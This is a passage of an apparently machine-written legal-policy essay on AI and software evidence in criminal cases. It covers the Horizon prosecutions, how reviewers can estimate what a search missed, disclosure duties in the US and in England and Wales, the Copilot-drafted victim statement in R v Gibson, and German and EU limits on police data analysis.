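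The Post Office prosecutions showed the dangers. Horizon, an accounting system supplied by Fujitsu, showed shortfalls in the accounts of local post office branches. Between 1999 and 2015, the Post Office and other prosecutors obtained more than 900 convictions of people who ran or worked in those branches, for offences such as theft and false accounting. One of them, Seema Misra, tried to obtain records of Horizon's faults before her trial in 2010. A jury convicted her of stealing about £74,000, and the judge sent her to prison while she was pregnant.

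In 2019 the High Court found that the original version of Horizon was "not remotely robust" and that its bugs could create false shortfalls. The Court of Appeal quashed 39 convictions in April 2021, including Misra's, and in May 2024 Parliament quashed hundreds more by statute.

The Post Office's failure to disclose what it knew about Horizon's faults was also a cause, and the Court of Appeal held that prosecuting people in that way was an abuse of process. The presumption and the non-disclosure made each other worse, because defendants who had to produce evidence of a fault needed records that belonged to the Post Office and Fujitsu.

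Presuming that a language model was working correctly would also not establish whether its output was true. "Working correctly" has a clear meaning for a system that adds up a day's takings. But a language model can invent a reference to Luton while working normally, because it works by producing plausible text.

The Ministry of Justice ran a call for evidence on reforming the presumption from January to April 2025, and the law did not change during that period. Like the drafters of Rule 707, reformers have the difficult task of separating software conclusions that require proof from the texts, photographs and timestamps that appear in almost every case.

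### How lawyers measure what a search missed

Civil litigation offers a practical way to validate software that predicts which documents are relevant. In a large lawsuit, each side may have to search millions of documents and hand over the relevant ones. US courts have accepted such software for this task since 2012, when a magistrate judge in New York approved it in *Da Silva Moore v. Publicis Groupe*. Reviewers can check its output without understanding its inner workings by reading a random sample of the documents it rejected.

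In a 1985 study by David Blair and M. E. Maron, lawyers defending a case about a train accident searched some 40,000 documents by keyword and believed they had found at least 75 per cent of the relevant ones. The researchers sampled the remaining documents and estimated that the searches had found about 20 per cent. The share of all relevant records that a search finds is called recall.

The same test would work on a seized phone. Suppose a model flags 800 messages, and detectives confirm that all of them are relevant. Another 100,000 messages remain unflagged. A reviewer reads 3,000 of these, chosen at random, and finds 6 that are relevant. The estimate then takes two steps:

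- Missed messages: 6 ÷ 3,000 × 100,000 = 200
- Recall: 800 ÷ (800 + 200) = 80 per cent

The sample contained only six relevant messages, and another random sample might have contained three or ten. The 95 per cent range for the number of relevant messages missed runs from about 73 to 435. Recall could therefore be as high as 92 per cent (800 ÷ 873) or as low as 65 per cent (800 ÷ 1,235). A court that heard only "80 per cent" would think the estimate was more precise than it is.

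A larger sample narrows the range. If the reviewer read 12,000 messages and found 24 relevant ones, the estimate would still be 80 per cent, but the range would shrink to roughly 73 to 86 per cent. If the reviewer found no relevant messages in 3,000, the model could still have missed some, but the reviewer could say with 95 per cent confidence that it had missed no more than about 100 and that recall was therefore at least 89 per cent.

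At ten seconds a message, a reviewer could read 3,000 messages in a little over eight hours, though checking the surrounding conversation would add to that. The reviewer should not know which messages the model flagged, so it helps to mix some flagged ones into the sample. "Relevant" must also include material that helps the suspect, or the test will measure only how well the model finds evidence for the prosecution.

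Recall counts all relevant messages equally, but a single message can decide a case. If just one of the 100,000 unflagged messages mentions the leaking boiler that explains the tools, a random sample of 3,000 has a 3 per cent chance of including it. The missed messages may also have something in common. A model might find nearly all the relevant messages in English and very few in Romanian, while overall recall still looks acceptable. Reviewers can detect this if they think to sample each language separately.

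This kind of sampling also tests only whether the model found the right records, not whether it interpreted them correctly. Reviewers have to measure positive predictive value, the share of the model's flags that are correct, separately on the flagged messages.

### Models that change faster than the tests

Opponents of a validation requirement argue that the studies would always be out of date. A careful study can take months, and by the time it appears the supplier may have replaced the model. Police would then have to choose between an old model with a known error rate and a better one whose error rate is unknown. The cost of testing could also favour the richer side, one of the objections to Rule 707 in LexBlog's *Machine Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules* (2026). A defendant with little money may be unable to hire an expert to question the prosecution's tests.

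A police force can deal with part of this by keeping to one version of the model and changing it only after new tests. It would give up some accuracy in the meantime, but it could tell a court which version it had used and how well that version performed.

Retesting also need not take months. Most of the effort goes into collecting test cases and establishing the right answers. Once a public body has done that, it can test each new version of a model on the same cases, perhaps within a day, and publish the results for prosecutors and defence lawyers. It would have to keep the cases secret, because a supplier that obtained them could train its model to pass.

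Sampling avoids the problem. A reviewer who reads 3,000 unflagged messages measures what the model missed when it searched that phone with that question. The result holds for that search even if the supplier later withdraws the model.

All of these replies depend on somebody knowing the right answers. A careful reader can supply them for finding messages, and a Romanian speaker can supply them for translation. The right answers about intent are much harder to establish. Testers could use old cases that ended in convictions, but some defendants plead guilty to things they did not do, and an acquittal does not prove innocence. A test built on such cases would partly measure whether the model's conclusions match those of past police and prosecutors. Until someone finds a better source of answers, a strict validation rule would let investigators use a model to find messages in which two people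 discuss a transfer, but not rely on its conclusion that they planned it.

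## The view that the defence must be told and allowed to test

Supporters of disclosure begin with notice, because a defendant who does not know that software suggested him as a suspect has no reason to ask about the model's error rate, what the detective typed, what other answers the model gave or which messages it did not process. *Cellebrite Dumps AI Into Its Cell Phone-Scraping Tool*, a Techdirt commentary, puts the chance that police tell magistrates about AI searches at almost zero, and the chance that defendants hear of them lower still. That is a guess, and a count would be hard to make because an undisclosed search leaves no trace in the court file.

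Cross-examining the detective helps only a little. He can say what he asked the model and what he read, but he does not know why it picked one message over another. He cannot find out by asking the model, because its explanation may be just more generated text, as Police Professional's *Why police have been told to pause their use of AI* (2026) points out.

In *Melendez-Diaz v. Massachusetts* (2009), the US Supreme Court held that a defendant has the right to question the analysts behind a laboratory certificate. But in 2015 a federal appeals court held that a map marker generated by Google Earth was not hearsay, because a program, not a person, had made it. On that reasoning, the defence would have the right to question a human analyst who concluded that two men had planned a theft, but not a model that produced the same conclusion. Andrea Roth, the Berkeley professor who commented on Rule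 707, argued in her 2017 article *Machine Testimony* that courts need safeguards suited to machines, including access to a system before trial and to its earlier outputs on the same subject.

### Seven things a defence lawyer could ask for

Suppose burglars break into a shop on a Thursday, and police seize six phones. A detective loads the contents of all six into one tool and asks the model who planned the break-in. The model names a former employee of the shop. The detective asks again, adding that the burglars used a crowbar, and the model names the man who wrote "you bring the tools on Thursday". On the third attempt, the model answers that the messages show no plan. The detective opens the message about tools, obtains a warrant and finds a crowbar in the man's van. In court the prosecution relies on the message and the crowbar.

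The man's lawyer would want to know that police used a model, and to see the prompts (the detective's questions and instructions) and the outputs. She would also want to know about the abandoned suspect, the contradictory third answer and the tool's measured error rates. She would want a chance to put her own questions to the tool, such as whether anyone in the messages mentions a leaking boiler.

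Prompts can be especially revealing because they show what the user wanted. In *R v Gibson*, which the Court of Appeal in London decided in September 2026, an officer had told Microsoft Copilot to write a victim's statement "to achieve the highest sentence" (Dolan and Hill, 2026, *AI-generated statements condemned by the Court of Appeal*).

### Duties in the United States

In *Brady v. Maryland* (1963), prosecutors withheld a statement in which Brady's accomplice admitted to the killing. The Supreme Court held that withholding favourable evidence violates due process if the evidence is material to guilt or punishment, even if the prosecutors acted in good faith. Later cases treat evidence as material if there is a reasonable probability that disclosing it would have changed the result. They also extend the duty to disclose to evidence known only to the police.

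The model's first answer in the burglary case helps the defence because it names somebody else. A prosecutor could reply with *Wood v. Bartholomew* (1995), in which the state had not told the defence that a witness's lie-detector test suggested deception. The Supreme Court found no breach because the results were inadmissible and it was speculative that they would have led the defence to anything useful. A court could treat a model's guess about a former employee in the same way. The defence would have a better argument if the model had cited real messages that the police then ignored, since those messages are evidence whether or not the model interpreted them correctly.

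*Giglio v. United States* (1972) extends the *Brady* duty to information that undermines a prosecution witness. In that case, one prosecutor had promised the main witness that he would not face charges, and the prosecutor who ran the trial did not know. The detective's three attempts would contradict testimony that the messages led him straight to the defendant, but they matter less if he testifies only about finding the crowbar. Under *United States v. Ruiz* (2002), prosecutors need not hand over this kind of information before a plea agreement, so a defendant who pleads guilty may never see it.

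Rule 16 of the Federal Rules of Criminal Procedure lets the defence inspect data and documents that are "material to preparing the defense", as well as the results of scientific tests. But it exempts internal documents that government agents make while investigating the case. Prosecutors could argue that this exemption covers prompts because they are like a detective's private notes. The Supreme Court has read "defense" to mean an answer to the government's case on guilt, which might exclude material for challenging the warrant. The federal appeals court for the western states allows discovery for that purpose, but its rulings do not bind courts elsewhere.

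The Jencks Act requires prosecutors to hand over a government witness's earlier statements on the subject of their testimony, but only after the witness has testified. The detective's prompts might count, and so might a model's summary that he had adopted as his own. The model's contradictory answers probably would not, because the model is not a witness. Roth's proposal on earlier outputs would fill this gap. All of these statutory and rule-based duties are federal, but most US prosecutions take place in state courts, whose rules range from narrower to much broader.

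### Duties in England and Wales

The Criminal Procedure and Investigations Act 1996 goes further in principle, because its duties begin before anyone has decided whether an item helps the defence. The Home Office's *Modernising the Criminal Disclosure Regime* (2026) sets out the steps. Investigators record and keep anything that may bear on the case. A disclosure officer lists whatever the prosecution does not plan to use, and the defence ordinarily receives the list of non-sensitive items. The prosecutor must then hand over any item that could reasonably be thought to weaken the prosecution case or help the defence.

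All three of the model's answers have some relevance to the burglary. But Calder and colleagues found no consensus on whether police must record, store and list drafts and other intermediate outputs, which they say include conversations with a model. They argue that a draft witness statement containing invented details should be listed even if officers corrected it, because the defence could use it to question the witness's reliability. In the Hertfordshire trial, the force had to disclose every version of each transcript and statement, which made more work for disclosure officers and prosecutors.

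In March 2025 the barrister Jonathan Fisher KC published a review of disclosure with 45 recommendations, according to LSE's *Dr Jonathan Fisher KC publishes report on improving disclosure* (2025). Police Professional's *Home Office backs AI-assisted disclosure reforms to reduce police bureaucracy* (2026) reports that the government accepted 35 of them in July 2026. In Crown Court cases, Crown prosecutors already have to prepare a document explaining how they are managing disclosure. Fisher wanted it to describe the technology used and how the prosecution had checked it. He also wanted an officer to certify that any advanced tool had been set up correctly and operated competently.

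The Home Office agreed in principle to a fuller document but would not require an officer's personal certificate, preferring to refer to organisation-wide assurance. The burglary defendant could learn from such assurance that the tool generally works, but not that the detective had mentioned a crowbar in the prompt.

Fisher also proposed an "intensive disclosure regime" for the most complex cases. The judge would decide at a special hearing what the defence is told about the prosecution's software and whether the defence gets access to it. The government has committed only to exploring a pilot. The Attorney General's Guidelines, which explain how to apply the 1996 Act, already encourage the defence to suggest search terms. A separate review by Sir Brian Leveson recommended that the prosecution run those searches, subject to the judge's decision, and disclose the results. The government accepted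 the principle and left the details for later. Its response does not address a question Eddison-Cook (2026) raises in *Paint by Numbers, Disclosure by Algorithm*, which is what a defence team that suspects the prosecution's AI missed something can request, "and from whom?"

The rules have lagged behind events. In June, prosecutors said they were "engaging with" defence teams and courts over allegations that a Derbyshire officer had used AI to create evidential material (Murphy-Johns, 2026, *Police officer being investigated ‘for using AI to create evidential material’*). Several rape convictions are under review, though the officer has not been charged. In August, the head of PoliceAI told forces to pause some uses of generative AI in criminal justice work, including preparing court statements.

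A record can also allow a prosecution to continue. In *R v FGD* (2026), the trial judge halted a rape trial after it appeared that the complainant had used AI to rehearse answers for cross-examination. The Court of Appeal reversed that decision, partly because the AI's side of the coaching was fully recorded, so a jury could read it and decide how much it had influenced the complainant. The appeal judges did not have the complainant's prompts, which would have improved the record. They suggested that police chiefs, prosecutors and the committee that writes criminal procedure rules consider regulating AI.

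The burglary case shows how unevenly the duties apply.

| What the defence wants | US federal courts | England and Wales |
|---|---|---|
| The fact that police used a model | No general rule requires it; *Brady* or *Giglio* may, depending on the case | The fuller disclosure document would probably state it |
| Prompts | Jencks Act, if the detective testifies and a court treats them as his statements | Probably belong on the list, but practice is unsettled |
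| Outputs | Rule 16, if prosecutors use them at trial or they are material to the defence; otherwise perhaps exempt as internal documents | Probably belong on the list, but practice is unsettled |
| The abandoned suspect | *Brady*, especially if the answer cites real messages | Likely to meet the test of assisting the defence |
| The contradictory answer | *Brady* or *Giglio*, but courts may call it speculation | Likely to meet the test, provided that police kept it |
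| Error rates | Rule 16, most clearly if an expert testifies | Partly, through assurance documents |
| Access to the system | At the judge's discretion | A judge could order it under the proposed regime for complex cases |

### The right to comment effectively

European courts ask more broadly whether the accused had a fair opportunity to answer the evidence. The leading recent case concerned EncroChat, a network of encrypted phones popular with organised criminals. French investigators hacked it in 2020 and shared users' messages with other countries, and police made about 6,500 arrests. France has refused to say how it obtained and processed the messages, citing "defence secrecy", according to Computer Weekly's *Germany European Court of Justice ruling on EncroChat*.

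The EU's highest court ruled in April 2024, in case C-670/22, on German prosecutors' use of EncroChat messages in a drugs case. As eucrim's *ECJ Ruled in EncroChat Case* explains, the court held that national courts must exclude evidence that will probably have a dominant influence on the findings of fact if the party facing it is unable "to comment effectively" on it. The court's press release, reproduced in Lawyers Week's *EncroChat*, describes the rule more narrowly, as covering evidence obtained in breach of the EU directive on cross-border evidence requests. A defendant in a purely domestic case would have to argue from the underlying right to a fair trial.

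In the burglary case, the prosecution would say that only the message and the crowbar influence the findings of fact, and that the defence can comment on both. A lead can determine whom police investigate and still have almost no influence, in this sense, on the verdict. The EncroChat test would therefore protect defendants mainly when prosecutors present a model's inference as evidence. Partouche and Berthélémy (2024), a French defence lawyer and a digital rights adviser, also criticise the ruling for offering little help from EU law. The ruling leaves the trial court alone to judge whether the defence can comment effectively.

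Computer Weekly's *German court finds hacked EncroChat phone evidence inadmissible* reports that the Berlin Regional Court excluded EncroChat evidence in December 2024 after looking closely at how the messages were collected. Prosecutors had said that the French took the data from a server in France, but the judges found that the French had taken it from handsets in Germany. The court's evidence included material that Britain's National Crime Agency had disclosed in British trials, so German defendants benefited from another country's disclosure rules. Germany's Federal Court of Justice, a higher court, had allowed EncroChat evidence in 2022. The European Court of Human Rights took up a similar complaint in 2023 over ByLock, a messaging app that Turkish courts treated as proof of terrorist membership.

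### Cases rebuilt to hide their first source

Disclosure duties fail if the prosecutor does not know where a case began. In 2013 Reuters reported that a unit of the US Drug Enforcement Administration passed agents tips from intercepts, informants and phone records, with instructions to keep the unit's role out of reports and testimony. Agents would learn, for example, that a certain vehicle would be at a certain place. Local police would find a traffic violation, stop the vehicle and search it, and the case file would begin with the stop. This practice is called parallel construction. The stop is easy to justify because the US Supreme Court allows police to stop a vehicle for a genuine traffic violation whatever their real motive.

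Parallel construction with a language model could look very much like good practice, because a detective who opens the original message and builds the case on it is doing what supporters of the lead-only view recommend. The difference is whether the report discloses that software pointed to the message, so that the defence can ask about the search. If the report mentions only "a review of the phone", the defence cannot ask about the former employee and may never discover that police searched a phone unlawfully, which could be a reason to exclude everything that followed.

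Classifying a tool as "intelligence-only", as British police do with Prometheus, does not amount to parallel construction. Police should still list relevant output on a schedule. But if they treat it as sensitive, they list it on a separate schedule that the defence does not receive, and disclosure then depends on a prosecutor recognising that it might help the accused.

### Trade secrets

Suppliers may object to disclosure even when prosecutors do not. The closest precedents involve software that interprets mixed DNA samples. In *People v. Chubbs* (2015), a California appeals court refused a defendant the source code of one such program, TrueAllele, after its maker claimed trade secrecy. In *State v. Pickett* (2021), a New Jersey appeals court ordered access to the same program's code under a protective order, which limits who may see material and how they may use it. In 2016, a federal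 judge ordered New York City's laboratory to show the defence the code of a DNA program it had written. An expert then found an undisclosed function that removed some data from the calculations.

Source code would be less useful with a language model, because it would not explain why the model took "tools" to mean burglary tools. The defence would learn more from the exact version and settings, the records that the retrieval step selected, and a user account on the system so that it could repeat the detective's questions. A supplier can provide all of these without revealing its code. It is more likely to resist disclosing the hidden instructions it adds to every user's question, but an instruction to "identify suspicious activity" might slant every answer. The law professor Rebecca Wexler argued in 2018 that trade secrecy should not be a ground for withholding evidence in criminal cases,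 because protective orders already keep secrets from competitors.

### The message to police in Maricopa County

The defence may learn very little from even a sincere disclosure. On 10 November 2026 the County Attorney's Office in Maricopa County, Arizona, e-mailed police agencies a template for disclosing AI use in arrest reports. According to the Phoenix Focal's *Maricopa County Attorney's Office Issues AI Disclosure Guidance* (2026), the officer declares that AI served "solely as an administrative writing aid", that every fact came from the officer's own investigation, and that AI did not establish facts, determine probable cause or form investigative conclusions. In the e-mail, the office admitted that prosecutors did not yet know exactly what judges expected.

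The template suits software that tidies an officer's prose. The detective in the burglary case could not honestly sign it, because a model had proposed the suspect. If a force included the template in every report, it would be false in the cases where the defence most needs to know about the model's role.

It may not satisfy judges either. Two days after the e-mail, police in the town of Gilbert arrested a woman after a domestic disturbance. The officer's report stated that it had been generated by Draft One, which drafts reports from body-camera audio. Commissioner Daniel Fenzel, who had released the drink-driving suspect earlier that month, found no probable cause for the most serious charge, mainly because the report described no specific threats and no movement towards the alleged victim. He found probable cause for two lesser charges, but gave the evidence limited weight because he had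 little information about the "extent of usage and contribution" of AI. A standard disclaimer would not supply that information, because it is the same in every case. California has gone further with a statute on AI-written reports.

### When a model looks for evidence that helps the accused

Prosecutors can also use models for disclosure. An average fraud case in Britain now contains more than four million documents, according to the Home Office's *AI to speed up justice under major disclosure reforms*. At ten seconds a document, one person working full time would need more than six years to look at them all. The government has agreed to amend the code of practice under the 1996 Act to make clear that police and prosecutors may use technology to find material that could help the defence and need not review every item by hand.

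In Utah, the Salt Lake County District Attorney, Sim Gill, uses AI to search body-camera video. Five officers at a 45-minute incident produce nearly four hours of footage. The software points prosecutors to moments that may matter, and Gill told KSL that he would then "put eyes on" those moments himself (*Salt Lake County prosecutors using AI to review evidence*). His duty of disclosure under *Brady* also covers the footage that the software does not flag.

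People also miss evidence. In December 2017 the rape trial of Liam Allan, a London student, collapsed after police handed over a record of about 40,000 messages from the complainant's phone. Police had held the messages all along, and some of them badly undermined the prosecution's case. A model searching for anything inconsistent with the allegation might well have found those messages.

But police can use a model to search for evidence that helps the defence only if they have some idea of what would help. A message about a leaking boiler looks irrelevant until the accused explains that he needed the tools for a repair. Police would therefore have to search again after receiving the defence statement, in which the accused sets out his case. Under Fisher's recommendation, the defence can object to how the prosecution searched, but should do so early and link the objection to that statement.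 This does little harm to an innocent person with a simple explanation, but other defendants may have good reason not to reveal their case before they know what the prosecution's search missed.

Leveson recommended that police and prosecutors use AI, after successful pilots, to summarise the items on lists of unused material, and the government supports the aim. For many items, the defence sees only the description on the list. If the summary of a conversation reads "discusses work and arranges to meet", the defence has no reason to ask for the messages about the boiler.

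If a model misses a message that helps the defence, US prosecutors cannot excuse the failure by blaming the model, because *Brady* applies regardless of good faith. But the defendant still has to find the message and show that it was material. In England and Wales, someone would also have to find the omission before an appeal court could consider whether it made the conviction unsafe. If the prosecution had sampled the documents its model rejected, it could at least give the court an estimate of how much the search had missed.

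Some US prosecutors avoid the problem by handing over everything. In the case of Jeffrey Skilling, former chief executive of Enron, the government gave the defence several hundred million pages. An appeals court held in 2009 that prosecutors had not suppressed evidence by failing to point out the helpful pages, partly because the files were searchable. That reasoning looks weaker if prosecutors have a model that could find those pages in an afternoon and the defence does not.

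### Cost, secrecy and too much paper

Police and prosecutors object that disclosure already takes too much of their time. The Home Office cites an estimate that in one year officers spent about 532,000 hours on disclosure work and case files that prosecutors then assessed as needing no further action. Recording every prompt and draft would add to this workload. The defence would also bear costs, and few legal aid lawyers can hire an expert in language models.

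Staged disclosure would limit the burden. In every case the prosecution could give a short notice naming the tool, its version and the tasks it performed. If an output had pointed to the defendant, the defence would also receive the prompts and answers about him, including any that named someone else. The judge would consider expert access to the system only if a real dispute remained. Eddison-Cook suggests that the parties might share a single expert to explain to the court how the prosecution used its tools. He concedes that this would be expensive and might not work in cases with four million documents.

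Police also have reason to keep some methods secret, because suspects could adapt if they learned exactly how investigators unlock a phone or which patterns a bank's software looks for. But the defence can usually test an inference without knowing these methods. In the burglary case, the lawyer needs to know what the detective asked and what the model answered, neither of which would reveal how police got into the phones. A US judge can issue a protective order, and an English judge can examine sensitive material privately and decide whether the public interest justifies withholding it. Either judge could also protect the former employee, who appears to be innocent and whose name and messages would otherwise go to the defendant.

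Too much disclosure can be as unhelpful as too little. A tool may log every search by every officer for months, and a lawyer on a fixed fee will not read 40,000 lines to find the three that concern her client. The police could filter the log by defendant, device and date before handing it over, and keep the full version in case the judge wants to check what they left out.

None of these arrangements helps people whom police never charge, because all the criminal disclosure duties depend on a prosecution. The former employee in the burglary case might lose a job after detectives called at his workplace, and he would have no right under these rules to learn that his name had come from a model. A customer whose bank reports him to the authorities is even worse off, because the law generally forbids the bank to tell him.

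## The view that some uses should be stopped or need a legal threshold

Disclosure comes too late for some of the people a model identifies. If the former employee in the burglary case lost his job because detectives questioned him at work, learning that software suggested him will not restore it. Supporters of restriction therefore want to stop some uses before they happen. They argue that certain documents and decisions should come from a person, with no model involved. They also argue that analysing bulk data intrudes on people's privacy and needs a justification, however accurate the analysis is. Better models would answer part of the first argument but strengthen the second, because they could reveal more about people from the same records.

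### The victim's statement in *R v Gibson*

In January 2026 a judge at Nottingham Crown Court sentenced Jerome Gibson to 44 months in prison. He had broken into the house where his former partner was staying and picked up a kitchen knife, and she fled on to a roof with her baby. Prosecutors had also charged him with controlling and coercive behaviour, but a plea deal left out that charge, according to West Bridgford Wire's *Abuser who forced ex-partner to flee on to roof with baby* (2026).

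Victims in England and Wales may describe the effects of a crime in a victim personal statement, which the judge can take into account. In this case a police officer uploaded the transcript of the victim's interview to Microsoft Copilot and asked for "the most impactful victim personal statement possible". The officer wanted it to focus on the knife but also cover "the abuse as a whole". Dolan and Hill recount that the officer quoted the sentencing guideline, told Copilot to make the statement meet the higher category of harm, and said it should make "a judge or reader weep when reading".

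Gibson sought permission to appeal against his sentence, partly on this ground. The Court of Appeal thought the statement read like advocacy, although it drew on the interview. But the sentencing judge had recognised this and relied only on the facts that Gibson had worn a balaclava and that the victim feared he meant to kill her. She had said both in her interview, so Copilot had not invented them. The court held that the statement had not increased the sentence, and this ground failed.

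The judges still called the officer's use of AI "deplorable". They ruled out police preparing any witness statement "in this way", and said that nobody should rely on such a statement in a criminal case. "In this way" could cover any statement that a model drafts from an interview, or only one written to increase the sentence. Dolan and Hill favour the narrower reading. They point out that police officers have long written statements for witnesses, who then read and sign them, and that the officer had corrupted the evidence and merely used AI to do it.

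The narrow reading does not cover every case, because a model can corrupt a statement without a bad instruction. The Hertfordshire tool that described "a woman of average height" was not told to exaggerate. In Gibson's case, the prompt asked for abuse that the plea deal did not cover, and a less careful judge might have punished him for it. Scottish Legal News' *And finally… you think?* reports that an Arizona appeal court ordered a new sentencing hearing for a man serving ten years for manslaughter, because an AI-generated video in which his victim appeared to address the judge was unreliable.

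English courts and their advisers are setting similar limits for other witnesses. Bond Solon's *Court of Appeal warns that AI use by witnesses may amount to* explains that, under *R v FGD*, a witness who uses AI to prepare for giving evidence may be receiving prohibited coaching. The Law Gazette reports that the judges thought the case "unlikely to be an isolated example". For civil cases, the Civil Justice Council recommended in October that witnesses of fact declare that AI had not generated or influenced the content of their statements, according to *Поліцейський з Англії попросив ШІ написати показання так, щоб суддя заплакав* (2026) in the Ukrainian legal newspaper Закон і Бізнес. Such a rule would allow software to correct spelling but would rule out both the Gibson and Hertfordshire statements.

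### The pause in England and Wales

Police had restricted this kind of drafting before the Court of Appeal ruled. On 8 June 2026 IBTimes UK's *UK Police Were Found Using AI in Court Statements* (2026), drawing on the Financial Times, reported that several forces had started using commercial AI tools for court statements and other criminal justice work without waiting for full assessments. According to Police Professional's *Officer under criminal investigation over alleged AI-generated evidence* (2026), Alex Murray, the head of PoliceAI, said that several forces had been told to stop drafting court statements and other materials with AI because of doubts about reliability. He knew of no prosecution that had collapsed because of AI misuse. The instruction he described seems narrower than the one in the opening of the IBTimes UK article, which says that forces across England and Wales had orders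 to halt.

Police chiefs formally launched PoliceAI on 10 June. NPCC's *New AI centre to free up frontline time, speed up justice* (2026) described the centre's job as "accelerating the responsible use of AI in forces", and the centre is developing its own tools to prepare and check case files. The pause therefore fits the validation view at least as well as the restriction view, since it stops forces from using unassessed tools but lets them adopt tools that pass assessment.

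Writing for the rights group Liberty, Cardoso (2026) argues in *Police use of AI* that voluntary oversight has failed. All police chiefs in England and Wales signed a covenant in 2023 promising transparent and accountable use of AI, but Liberty says they have not yet kept that promise. Cardoso wants Parliament to pass a general framework for police technology and give PoliceAI the power to regulate. But PoliceAI builds tools for police forces and would then also decide whether those tools were acceptable, which is a reason to give the power to another body.

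### Two investigations in Derbyshire

Derbyshire Constabulary is involved in two separate inquiries, and neither has produced a finding of wrongdoing.

One is the criminal investigation that Derbyshire police announced in June, which led to the review of several rape convictions. The force said an officer was alleged to have perverted the course of justice by using AI to create evidential material in a number of cases. According to Police Professional, the officer allegedly told a chatbot to produce paperwork that would influence charging decisions. Cardoso's article presents the biased prompts partly as fact, but they remain an allegation. Cedar News' *Angleterre : enquête sur un policier et des preuves par IA* (2026) reports that the officer was suspended and still under investigation in late October.

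The other is a misconduct inquiry by the Independent Office for Police Conduct, the police complaints watchdog for England and Wales. TechSpot's *UK detective investigated for allegedly using Microsoft Copilot to make decisions* (2026) reports that the force referred a senior detective to the watchdog on 23 June, after an internal review. The detective allegedly entered sensitive case information into Copilot and used it to form policy decisions, assess risks and justify decisions in criminal investigations. Derbyshire had approved Copilot in May 2025 for tasks such as drafting reports, on condition that officers did not enter operational, sensitive or personal data.

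The two inquiries probably concern different people. Daily News' *Senior UK Police Detective Investigated for Using AI to Maintain Case Records* says they do, but it is a short, unsigned summary. The different allegations and investigating bodies are consistent with that claim.

The allegations about the senior detective, if true, show why supporters of restriction worry about the use of models to make decisions as well as to write documents. Senior investigators record their main decisions and the reasons for them, and a defence lawyer can search that record for flaws at trial. If a model supplied the reasons, the lawyer would be questioning the detective about reasoning that the detective never did.

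In April 2026 a senior prosecutor decided to continue prosecuting a boy for an offence he allegedly committed when he was 11. Her written record of the decision cited a nonexistent court ruling three times. The chief prosecutor for the area confirmed her decision six days later, and the boy's lawyers discovered the error only after receiving the record in October. The High Court called the prosecutor's explanation "unsatisfactory" but held that the error had not changed the outcome, according to Bot Mutiny's *CPS Prosecutor Relied on Nonexistent Case in Decision to Prosecute Child* (2026). The Guardian understood that the false citation came from an AI response to an internet search.

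Such errors also occur outside the police. Bot Mutiny's *Bureau Trawl Shared With Guardian Finds at Least 25 England and Wales* (2026) reports that the Bureau of Investigative Journalism found at least 25 court cases in England and Wales in 2026 with undisclosed AI use or other AI problems. The Bureau searched published judgments, so its count leaves out cases that ended without one. Several of the 25 involve lawyers who cited invented rulings, and these cases provide little evidence of how well models analyse data from seized phones.

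### Why the ACLU wants officers to write their own reports

The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), a US rights group, argued in a December 2024 paper by Jay Stanley that police departments should not let officers use AI to draft reports. The paper covers software such as Draft One, which produces text that the officer edits before filing.

Some of the objections concern error and bias, which better models could reduce, but others would hold even for a very accurate model. A police report records what the officer saw and remembered, including things the camera missed. An officer who reads a fluent draft first may absorb its version of events, and nobody can later separate the officer's own memory from the software's account. Having to explain a stop or search in their own words also makes officers consider whether the law allowed it, and Stanley feared that they would lose this reminder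 if software wrote the explanation.

Some prosecutors agreed. In September 2024 the prosecutor's office for King County, which includes Seattle, told police chiefs that it would not accept reports written with the help of AI. A ban may also slow police down less than suppliers suggest. Ian Adams, the former officer who warned about omissions, and his colleagues found in an experiment in Manchester, New Hampshire, that AI drafting did not help officers write reports faster.

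The argument about memory does not apply to seized messages, because the detective did not witness the conversation about the tools and the original text survives whatever the model writes about it. The argument about discipline still applies. A detective who must explain in an affidavit why a message suggests burglary may notice that it does not, and pasting in a model's explanation removes the need to think about it.

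### Germany's limits on police data analysis

These concerns are separate from the objection that police software went through a person's records. Germany's Federal Constitutional Court ruled on that objection in February 2023, striking down parts of the state police laws of Hesse and Hamburg that allowed automated analysis of stored data. Hesse was already using hessenDATA, a platform built on software from Palantir, the company behind Nectar. The platform connects police databases that officers previously had to search one by one.

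The court found that analysing data interferes with people's right to decide how others use their personal information, even when the police already hold the data lawfully. Police had collected each record for a particular purpose, and using it for another is a further interference. The analysis is also an interference in itself, because connecting records can reveal things that no single record shows. For example, a woman who reported a stolen bicycle may appear in police files as a witness. If software links her telephone number to a suspect's, she becomes part of an investigation although she has done nothing to cause it.

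The seriousness of the interference depends on what data police may include and which methods they may use. The court considered a search for a known person in a small set of records relatively mild. It was more concerned about open-ended searches for patterns in large amounts of data about people who are not suspects. Self-learning systems could add to the interference, because people may no longer be able to trace how the systems reach their results.

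The legal threshold rises with the seriousness of the intrusion. If a law allows far-reaching analysis, police may use it only to protect especially important interests, such as life, limb or liberty, and only if facts point to an identifiable danger. The Hamburg and Hesse laws also allowed analysis to prevent listed crimes without such facts. The court declared Hamburg's provision void and let Hesse use its provision, with restrictions, until the end of September 2023.

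The ruling concerns police work to prevent crime, so it does not directly govern a phone that police seize after a burglary. Its reasoning still applies to language models, because they make the kind of connection that worried the court. If a model processes the contents of six phones and infers that two people planned a transfer, it has produced new information about them. Under the court's reasoning, the state would need to justify the search even if the inference were true.

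### Airline passengers and self-learning systems

The EU's highest court set more specific conditions in June 2022, in a case brought by a Belgian human rights group against the screening of airline passengers (C-817/19). An EU directive requires airlines to give governments their passengers' booking details. National units automatically compare these details with police databases and with criteria set in advance, such as combinations of route and payment method.

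The court upheld the directive but interpreted it narrowly. Governments may use the data only against terrorism and serious crime with an objective link to air travel. The criteria must cover facts that point away from suspicion as well as towards it. The units may not use self-learning systems that can change the criteria without human intervention, because the directive refers to criteria set in advance. The court added that if nobody can understand why a program flagged a passenger, the passenger may have no effective way to challenge the result in court.

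A language model would meet only some of these conditions. It will not change its own criteria if police keep to one version. But nobody can write down the criteria it uses to pick out a suspicious conversation, so the court's concern about effective challenge would remain. The ruling applies to passenger data, and lawyers would have to argue for extending it to seized phones. The EU's AI Act separately bans predicting from profiling alone that a person will commit a crime.

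The court also required a person to review every match before the authorities take action against a passenger. It had evidence that in 2018 and 2019, reviewers found that at least five out of six people flagged by the automated comparison were false matches. Reviewers must follow clear rules that apply to everyone, and their conclusion takes precedence over the automated result. This is stricter than a policy that only tells detectives to verify leads, because it specifies what the check must involve and lets a court examine the check afterwards.

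### Naming what police may look for

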